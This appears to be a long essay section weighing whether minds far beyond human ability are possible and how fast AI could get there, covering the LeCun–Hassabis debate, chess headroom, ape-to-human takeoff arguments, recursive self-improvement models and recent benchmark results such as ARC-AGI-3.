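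### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his account of three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster.

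Deutsch's argument leaves plenty of room for the first kind. Electronic components run about ten million times as fast as neurons. An artificial mind probably could not use all of that speed, because one human thought may take an enormous number of electronic operations. If it could, it would do a year's thinking in about three seconds. Speed also helps less with some problems than with others. If every extra item doubles the work, as it roughly does when a computer looks for the shortest route through a list of cities, a machine ten million times faster can handle only 23 more items in the same time. However, computers can often find a nearly perfect route quickly, so this limit matters mainly when the answer must be perfect.

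Adding more minds may also bring diminishing returns. In the comments on the guide, a reader called PhilGoetz claimed that significant advances per scientist fell 1,000- to 10,000-fold from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, because a field can pay attention to only so many papers. Others thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment had become much harder than the last. PhilGoetz had not published his figures, so they are weak evidence, but both explanations suggest that a million artificial scientists would achieve much less than a million times what one could. If attention is the bottleneck, though, it would limit machines that could read everything less than it limits people.

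The third kind is the one that Deutsch denies. Pablo and Leo, in the online encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, define it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom's examples are the gap between people and other animals, and the gap between people with and without a particular mental ability. Humans have specialised machinery for vision, so they recognise a face at a glance, but they have to write computer programs by slow general reasoning. A machine might have specialised machinery for programming, and spot a mistake in a program just as easily.

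Even if Deutsch is right about quality, the other two kinds might be enough for a successor. Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence of any one kind could eventually build the others.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions and that each must be finite, since every other physical quantity seems to be. He then asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit. The question is fair, but there are good reasons to think we are not. Evolution did not select for the best possible mind, and a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy its owner can eat. The first species able to build a civilisation would do so long before evolution could improve its brain much further. We should therefore expect our intelligence to be near the minimum that a civilisation requires,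 and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the highest level possible.

Kelly also expects that no single machine will do everything better than people, just as no single machine can outrun, outlift and outcut a person. But a successor could be a collection of systems, each better than people at one job, that together take over all the jobs.

### The argument between LeCun and Hassabis

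In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public over whether humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in their heads.

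Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He thought the same of the large neural networks behind today's AI systems. He was also less impressed by human failures at chess than by the fact that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the 747.

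His claim was about what such a system could learn in principle. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he considered existing AI systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

LeCun answered at length in a paper he co-wrote. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people call themselves general only because they judge generality by the tasks humans can do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that play much better are fairly easy to write, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards. Unlike a Turing machine with unlimited resources, a real brain has limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The paper adds that we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

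The Carlsen example shows that it is possible to play chess better than people do. It doesn't show that people lack general intelligence, which concerns how many different things a mind can learn, not how well it does one of them. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. They propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is close to what most people mean by general intelligence, but without humans as the yardstick.

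The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, though he denies that they would want to dominate anyone. For engineers, the important disagreement is about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that specialises in folding proteins to beat one that has to fold both proteins and laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But a general system could call on a specialist program when it needed one, as a person uses a calculator, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system could be broad by containing specialists. The advantages of specialisation therefore don't rule out a machine that is better than people at nearly everything.

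### Universal intelligence and the free lunch

Hassabis's distinction depends on the meaning of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments, giving less weight to environments that take longer programs to generate. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, so an environment whose program is 10 bits longer counts 1/1,024 as much.

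This formula supports LeCun's claim that humans fall far short of universality. It also supports the idea that there is room above us, because Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. But no computer could run AIXI, so the formula does not show how close a real machine could get to the top. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest programs, and an odd enough choice would change which agents rank highest. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, acknowledged with Hutter that nobody could yet turn the definition into a practical test.

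LeCun also relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These show that no learning or search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose there are four lights, each on or off, and you can see three of them. Whatever the three are doing, the fourth can be on or off, so over all 16 patterns every rule for guessing it is right exactly half the time. A rule can do better only if some patterns are more common than others and it favours those.

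Most possible problems have no pattern. A rule that answers yes or no from 300 on-or-off facts could need a table with 2^300 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No brain or machine could memorize such a rule.

The theorems therefore support LeCun against anyone who thinks a finite mind could be good at everything, but not against Hassabis, who accepted that point and made a weaker claim. They also do not establish how much better than people a machine could be at the problems that actually arise, because those problems have a great deal of structure. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the theorems in a similar way, by giving simple environments more weight, so some agents can be better than others overall.

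Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a machine divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. But a machine would not have to divide the energy equally, and what it learned from one task could help with others, as learning algebra helps a student with physics.

### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that human intelligence has its distinctive form because people have limited time, computation and communication. Other animals face the same limits, but machines can escape much of each, which suggests where there might be room for more capable minds.

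A human lifespan limits how much a person can learn from experience. Even someone who lived to 100 would have less than a million hours of it, so people have to learn from few examples. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Machines can gather experience in parallel, so a thousand robots working around the clock would accumulate a million hours in six weeks. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculated that a person would have to talk without stopping for more than 5,000 years to say that many words. Later models have trained on far more text.

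People cannot add computing power to their brains, so they divide hard problems into smaller ones. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use memorised sequences and intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and take about 50 moves. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have little structure that anyone could learn. Go experts have similarly found some AI moves alien because they serve no visible intermediate goal and simply give a slightly better chance of winning many turns later.

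People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths thinks language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals make up for this. Machines can copy what they have learned directly to other machines. GPT-3 stored its learning in 175 billion numbers. Reading them aloud at ordinary speaking speed, one word per number, would take more than 2,000 years, but one computer could copy them to another over a fast connection in a few minutes.

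Henrich's model of cultural learning shows how much the last difference might matter. The number of learners needed to maintain a skill is e^(α/β − ε), where α is how far the typical learner falls short of the expert, β is how widely the learners vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. If copying is perfect, α is zero and the number falls to about 0.56, so a single machine would be enough, while the human examples needed hundreds or thousands of people. But if the copies also behave identically afterwards, β is zero and the skill does not improve, so a population of copied machines would keep everything it had learned but would have to try different things to progress.

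Escaping limits on time and computation also has a drawback. These limits force people to find solutions short enough to remember and teach, and some of those solutions work on other problems. Breaking a task into parts helps with far more than the Rubik's cube, whereas a list of the cube's shortest solutions is useless for anything else. A machine with unlimited resources might never need to find the more general method.

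Machines also face these limits in some areas. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology, where data are scarce for everyone, and programs that have to learn what a new user wants before the user gives up. In these cases, a machine would need something like the human talent for learning from a few examples.

### How much room is there in chess?

Chess gives a rare measurement of the room above the best human, because players have ratings and the game has a best possible way to play. The Elo system turns the difference d between two ratings into the expected score of the weaker player, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half:

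E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Vinding puts a beginner's chess rating at around 300 and Carlsen's highest rating at 2882, and cites estimates that perfect play would be rated around 3600. The best human is therefore about 700 points below perfect play and more than 2,500 points above a beginner. This contradicts the popular picture in which the dullest person and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence and a superintelligence is far above them both. Vinding adds that computers took more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion, even though they became a million times more powerful in that time.

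The small gap is less reassuring when we convert it into results, because the weaker side still loses nearly every contest. With the exact rating difference of 718 points, the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1.6%, close to the 1.5% that Vinding reports. Carlsen at his peak would draw about one in every 30 games against a perfect player and lose the rest.

The estimate for perfect play may also be too low. The strongest chess programs are already rated around 3600 or more on lists based on games between programs, though they seldom play rated games against people, so these ratings are not quite on the same scale as Carlsen's. The rules of chess also limit how high a rating can go. Most experts think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a careful player can sometimes draw with a much better one, and each draw lowers the better player's rating.

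Another way to measure the gap between programs and the best humans is to make the stronger side start without one of its pieces. The chess program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, a handicap that would normally be decisive between two grandmasters. Grandmasters have also won games at these odds, particularly when they had more time to think. These results suggest that the room above the best humans is worth something like a knight in a fast game, which sounds much larger than 700 points.

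Other tasks leave much less room, or much more. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever do it better. LeCun notes that people once made careers out of compiling tables of logarithms, arithmetic that computers now do vastly faster. Chess is somewhere between the two, and it is an unusually closed task, with a fixed goal and a board that shows everything relevant. Deutsch points out that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from directing the search more narrowly towards winning, whereas a mind with general intelligence could decide to lose or invent a different game.

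Scientific research has no perfect score, and each discovery changes what researchers can look for next, so a small advantage could grow in a way it cannot in chess. But research can also be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Kelly argues that nobody could cure cancer just by reading and thinking, because somebody has to do the experiments, and cells take time to grow. A more capable mind would have the greatest advantage in subjects such as mathematics, where most of the work is thinking. In medicine it would still have to wait for cells to grow, although it could choose better experiments, run many at once and share the results with every copy of itself.

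## Does the gap between apes and humans predict a sudden gap between humans and machines?

If minds far more capable than ours are possible, machines might become that capable within months or over many decades. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to the evolution of one line of apes into humans, the last time that minds improved so much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this argument for many years. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, contains a recent version of it:

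1. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, such as a visual cortex and a hippocampus, and no extra part for engineering.
2. The most obvious difference is that it is three or four times as large, and it grew to that size gradually.
3. Humans have nevertheless gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have not.
4. Somewhere between the two, then, a modest improvement in the brain must have brought an enormous increase in what its owners could do.
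5. Machines may have a similar region of steep returns, and engineers can make a system three or four times as large in far less time than evolution took.

The argument works only if the change in the brain was modest. Brain size is easy to measure. But in *New report*, an outline of a paper he wrote in 2013, Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, to better "software", meaning the way the brain processes information. Nobody knows how to measure that change, so nobody can show that it was small.

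In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used evolutionary time as a rough measure of how hard gains in intelligence were to find. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the later gains do not seem to have been much harder to find. The argument is, as he said, "incredibly oversimplified", because selection for intelligence may have been much stronger in one period than in the other.

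### A small change with a large effect

Steep returns of this kind would be a threshold effect, which Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate with a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, a single neutron produces about 100 in total, counting itself (1 / (1 − 0.99)), and the reaction dies out. If each leads to 1.01 new ones, the thousandth generation alone contains about 21,000 (1.01^1000), and the number keeps growing. An engineer can raise the average from 0.99 to 1.01 by adding a little more uranium, without changing how any individual atom behaves.

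The multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, determines whether a chain reaction grows, but its speed also depends on the delay between generations. Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reaction in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Yudkowsky recounts that each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and that the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. That is 14 doublings, or roughly a 16,000-fold increase. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of the split atoms. With the same multiplication factor and no delay, the number would have doubled ten times a second, leaving Fermi far less time to stop the reaction.

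Yudkowsky added that he did not mean to argue by analogy from uranium. The example shows that a smooth change in a cause can have a sudden effect, but he still needs evidence that minds work the same way.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, published the most influential reply in 2018. He argued that chimpanzees did not evolve under much pressure to design technology, do science or accumulate culture, so it should not be surprising if a few simple changes would make them much better at those things. Evolution does not select for abilities because they will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though their group gains a lot. Once these abilities began to affect survival, they improved quickly.

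In the same way, someone who has run every day for ten years and then takes up swimming will improve at it very suddenly, because she has only just begun to practise.

Christiano expected the usefulness of AI systems to rise smoothly, because developers have always trained them to be useful and discarded the ones that are not. A machine at the chimpanzee's stage on the way to human ability would already be very useful, whereas a chimpanzee is nearly useless as a worker because nothing ever selected it for work.

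A smooth takeoff could still be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

The history of technology gives his view some support. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to forecast AI, looked for single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress. When it wrote *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it had verified only about five. It also doubted the argument from brain size, because if larger systems brought disproportionate gains, developers would notice and would already be using enormous systems by the time they approached human ability.

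GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is more than a thousandfold increase, equivalent to five or six successive enlargements by the size ratio between a chimpanzee's brain and ours. These enlargements brought large improvements, but none produced a system that outclassed people as people outclass apes. However, parameters are not neurons, and there could still be a threshold at a larger scale.

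### Machines that start with human culture

The cultural intelligence hypothesis supports a different reply. If the first good learners had little to learn, humans' rise depended on both a stock of knowledge and the ability to learn from it, which grew together.

A language model starts with a large part of human knowledge, and its developers have always selected it for making good use of what it reads. The model could still improve quickly, but not by suddenly gaining access to that knowledge.

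Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, answered a related claim, that training will create something inside an AI system that improves much faster than the training itself, as human civilisation improved much faster than evolution. Pope argued that this happened in humans because genes do not record what an animal learns during its life, so almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Humans gained enormously when culture let them keep it. AI training already stores what a system learns in the system itself, so a new process would have no comparable loss to eliminate.

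Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that science and cumulative technology can begin only once. The leap in human abilities, Vinding adds, happened gradually between early and modern humans, long after the split from chimpanzees, as people exchanged ideas and built books and instruments that helped them have better ideas. Someone who credits the leap to better individual brains will expect too much from one improved machine working alone.

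These replies work well against the idea that machines will repeat the human transition, but less well against the idea that they will have a transition of their own, because machines can copy skills directly to one another and may eventually be able to redesign themselves.

### Could engineers repeat evolution's mistake?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply by asking why chimpanzees have good memories and social skills but so little culture. He gave rough odds for three explanations: culture may not be much use until an animal's other abilities are good enough (40%), it may have been useful without evolution selecting for it (45%), or it may have been too complex to evolve until the other abilities were in place (15%). Only the second supports Christiano's reply. Under the other two, even a process that aimed at usefulness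 from the start would produce a sudden improvement once the other abilities were ready.

Ngo supported the first explanation with a result about copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten people before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, the chain averages twenty people, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts. This is similar to the critical number of learners in Henrich's model. However, some skills are much easier to copy than others, so each may have its own threshold, and the number of skills a group can keep might still rise smoothly.

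Ngo also doubted that engineers would avoid evolution's oversights. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). Computers improve while researchers overlook a good idea, so the idea may produce a much larger jump than if someone had used it at once. Developers may also train their systems on whatever is easy to measure, such as exam questions, and hope the skills carry over to other work. They would then be selecting for something other than usefulness, as evolution did.

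Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. He moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the arguments were speculative and knew they left out most of the relevant factors.

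Another reason for caution is that Christiano's argument does not require developers to find every improvement, only to keep choosing more useful systems over less useful ones, which even careless developers do. So far their systems have behaved much as he predicted. They have earned money despite lacking many human abilities, because people do what the systems cannot, and leading AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year.

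In *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky accept part of the culture reply. They allow that language and science may not act as thresholds for machines, which had some knowledge of both from the start. But a different missing ability might, such as long-term memory or the capacity to keep learning after training. If several abilities must all be good enough before any of them is much use, the last to arrive could suddenly make the whole system far more capable. Nobody knows which change mattered most in humans, so nobody can tell how close machines are to a similar point. This makes the argument hard to refute or support.

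They also say their case doesn't need a fast takeoff. They think machines will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, and that this will be fatal at any speed. A possible threshold matters to them because it makes waiting dangerous. They compare waiting to watching early hominids make fire and deciding to pay attention once they are halfway to the Moon. Machines that overtook people slowly could still destroy them, but a slow takeoff would leave more time to find and correct mistakes. Speed therefore affects the outcome unless people would fail to solve alignment even with that time.

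The gap between apes and humans is good evidence that a modest biological change can eventually lead to enormous power. It is a weak forecast for machines because so much of that power came from culture, which machines already have. Yudkowsky himself recommended in 2013 that people stop comparing historical events and study how much each improvement in intelligence contributes to the next.

### AI that improves AI

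Apes have never designed better brains for themselves, and humans have built on their own discoveries with brains that stayed much the same. AI researchers, however, increasingly use AI to build AI. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion once machines surpassed people at designing machines. Whether that happens depends on how much each generation of machines contributes to the next.

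Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each extra bit of performance takes far more work than the last. For example, a machine might put in a million units of work and gain only the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8 units of ability. Reinvesting those units would gain it practically nothing more. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", a machine improves its own software and acquires more hardware so quickly that it far surpasses people before anybody can respond.

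In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues worked out what separates these cases. They measure AI progress by algorithmic efficiency, which triples when researchers find a way to train an equally capable system with a third of the computation. They ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

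They measure feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which yearly improvements in efficiency rise when efficiency itself rises by 1%. Growth speeds up if the elasticity is above 1, the same threshold as for neutrons in a chain reaction, because doubling efficiency then more than doubles the yearly improvements. With an elasticity of 1.2, doubling efficiency multiplies the yearly improvements by 2.3, so the growth rate rises by about 15%. With an elasticity of 0.8, it multiplies them by only 1.7, and the growth rate falls by about 13%.

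Two feedback loops contribute to the total. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and more efficient methods produce more capable AI, which helps with research. Growth sustains itself if

s + p × u × c > 1

- s is the effect of existing efficiency on further improvements, with research effort held fixed.
- p is the effect of research effort on improvements.
- u is the effect of AI capability on research effort.
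- c is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

In most industries s is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The condition can then be rewritten as

[p / (1 − s)] × u × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They base c on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a system's results on many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency increases 2.7-fold. u must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

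The threshold is easier to understand over a year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, seven points have roughly the effect of tripling research effort, which is enough to triple efficiency again without more staff or chips.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, a year's gain of seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, so progress would slow if staff and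 computing power stopped growing.

The staff figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. Most of the other evidence they collect also comes from people's impressions of their own work or from the companies themselves:

| Evidence | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial, 2025 | Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools | METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems |
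| Survey of technical workers, 2026 | AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Self-reported to METR |
| Code added per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about eightfold | Anthropic's own figure |
| Choosing the better research decision, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic's own figure |
| Share of research computing used by AI coding tools | Up 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | OpenAI's own figure |

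Some of these numbers are less impressive than they look. An engineer who adds eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as much progress, and a 100-fold rise may start from almost nothing. AI systems beat people on well-defined optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. The trend is upward, though, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. If the fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, Anthropic would be at the threshold.

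Small changes in the other inputs also matter. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but one 2026 estimate for the whole training process is tenfold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if research effort has grown faster than they assumed, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, the threshold rises. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself at present but seems to be getting stronger.

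Forecasters disagree too. In a METR study in August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as better hardware, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of general forecasting, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. This could happen without the acceleration in the METR study, because each improvement could be harder to make than the last even if a machine did all the research.

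### What could slow the loop down

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar condition by a different route, using a reproduction number like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI would help later research, χ is the fraction of that help that reaches the next system after testing and training, and σ is how quickly research becomes harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. More spending speeds up progress without necessarily changing R, so progress can be fast while R is below 1. It can also be unremarkable just after R passes 1.

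The delay between generations limits the speed, as it did with Fermi's neutrons. If R is 2, an improvement's effect can at most double with each new system. If developers take six months to turn one system into the next, each doubling takes at least six months, however much research effort they add.

Burtsev simulated how long machines would take to reach human-level ability and then a much higher level. He set the starting pace so that, without feedback, machines would reach human level in 24 years, in line with expert surveys.

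| Strength of feedback (a) | Does R exceed 1? | Years to human level | Further years to the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | No | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | Briefly | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | Yes | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | Yes | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose where to put the two levels, so these results are not forecasts. The second row is the most useful because it shows that feedback that never sustains itself still brings the higher level 22 years closer. The loop could therefore make a substantial difference even if it is below the threshold. The model also assumes that research gets harder as it approaches a limit, which eventually brings R back below 1 unless someone finds a new approach.

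Several laboratories together might also pass the threshold when none does so alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival, which reads its papers and hires its staff. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across the two laboratories. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

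Progress can speed up over time even while each advance takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) attributes this to more people working in parallel and to tools such as printing that save them from repeating one another's work. The paper counts AI development as recursive self-improvement only if each generation of the system produces a successor that can improve AI further with less work, or improve it more with the same resources. Rising test scores alone cannot show that this is happening.

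The loop also depends on testing ideas by training systems, which AI cannot replace by thinking. One estimate is that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, not final training runs. Progress may also stall if AI helps with only part of the work. If training has two stages of equal cost and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 45%. Even if that stage became free, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that fade unless AI starts to help with the remaining stage.

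They think an acceleration is more likely at first in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Machines might then be far ahead of people in those subjects and still lag in messier ones, so the gap would look very unlike the one between humans and apes. But a system built only to score well on narrow tests might discover a method that let machines learn almost anything from a few examples, and the narrow lead could then quickly become a general one.

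## What do measurements of AI systems show about the human level?

How soon AI could surpass people depends partly on whether progress slows near the human level. If human ability is close to a natural limit, progress should slow as machines approach it. If the differences between people are small compared with the full range of possible ability, machines should pass quickly from the weakest human level to the strongest. Machines have now crossed the human range in enough fields to test these predictions.

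### From novice to champion

The popular scale of intelligence places an ordinary person very close to Einstein. It implies that a machine improving steadily from a mouse's level would take a long time to match the ordinary person and would pass Einstein soon afterwards. The blogger Scott Alexander once found this convincing, but in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* he writes that data from Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, suggest otherwise.

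AI Impacts researched how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best people at chess, Go, draughts, the strategy game StarCraft and labelling photographs. Chess took the longest, according to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

| Field | Years to cross the human range | Years of further progress, up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 | about 11 |
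| Go | more than 30 | 3 |
| Draughts | 33 to 38 | 13, ending in perfect play |
| StarCraft | about 20, to a high professional level | – |
| Photographs | 3, from untrained to trained human level | – |

In chess, Go and draughts, machines improved gradually through the human range and kept improving after they passed the human champions. Draughts programs stopped improving only when no better play was possible.

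This is weaker evidence against the Einstein picture than it seems. A beginner and a champion differ mostly in practice, so the table shows how far training can take a person and is little evidence of how much their brains differ. Engineers also refined the game programs by hand for decades, which made their progress slow. The crossing in image labelling took three years and relied on neural networks, so it may be a better guide to current systems.

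Recent crossings have also been quick. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version. It then solved the last one, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the tier can no longer distinguish a very good system from a better one. Epoch's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores partly reflected mistakes in the test.

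People write tests like this one to be just beyond current systems, so scores always start near zero, and the test covers only a narrow range of ability. The rise from 5% to 100% in fourteen months is therefore a smaller leap than it looks.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

FrontierMath tests what a system can do in a subject it has studied. The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, come closer to measuring general intelligence because they test how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes these versions as measures of passive intelligence, since the system has nothing to explore.

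ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out how the game behaves by trying things, guess what counts as winning and plan a way to get there. Human players can solve all of the games. At launch, the best AI system scored about half a percent.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores come from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did.

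| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |

Astra cost less to run with more reasoning because it finished the games in fewer moves. The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter but made a large difference in the Standard harness. This suggests that Astra failed in the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of its earlier reasoning, and rarely because it couldn't learn the rules.

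OpenAI had complained about this roughly five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with them. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions.

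Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did this by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented. In these games, Astra evidently can reason about abstract relations, an ability that Penn and colleagues thought only humans had.

Scores have risen further since then. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter, and that the winning score in the foundation's yearly contest on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The contest result is more surprising because the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, beat 3,542 other teams using openly available AI with no internet connection, according to her press release in FinanzNachrichten, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Solving these puzzles therefore no longer takes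 the resources of a giant company.

High scores on these games do not show that a system can learn everything a human can. The games are small, a computer can tell when the player has won, and developers have known since March what kind of puzzle to expect. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### The length of a task

METR tried to find a measure that would not run out as quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time that skilled people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people on a collection of mostly software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the system's horizon, the curve says that

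odds of success = (h / t)^β

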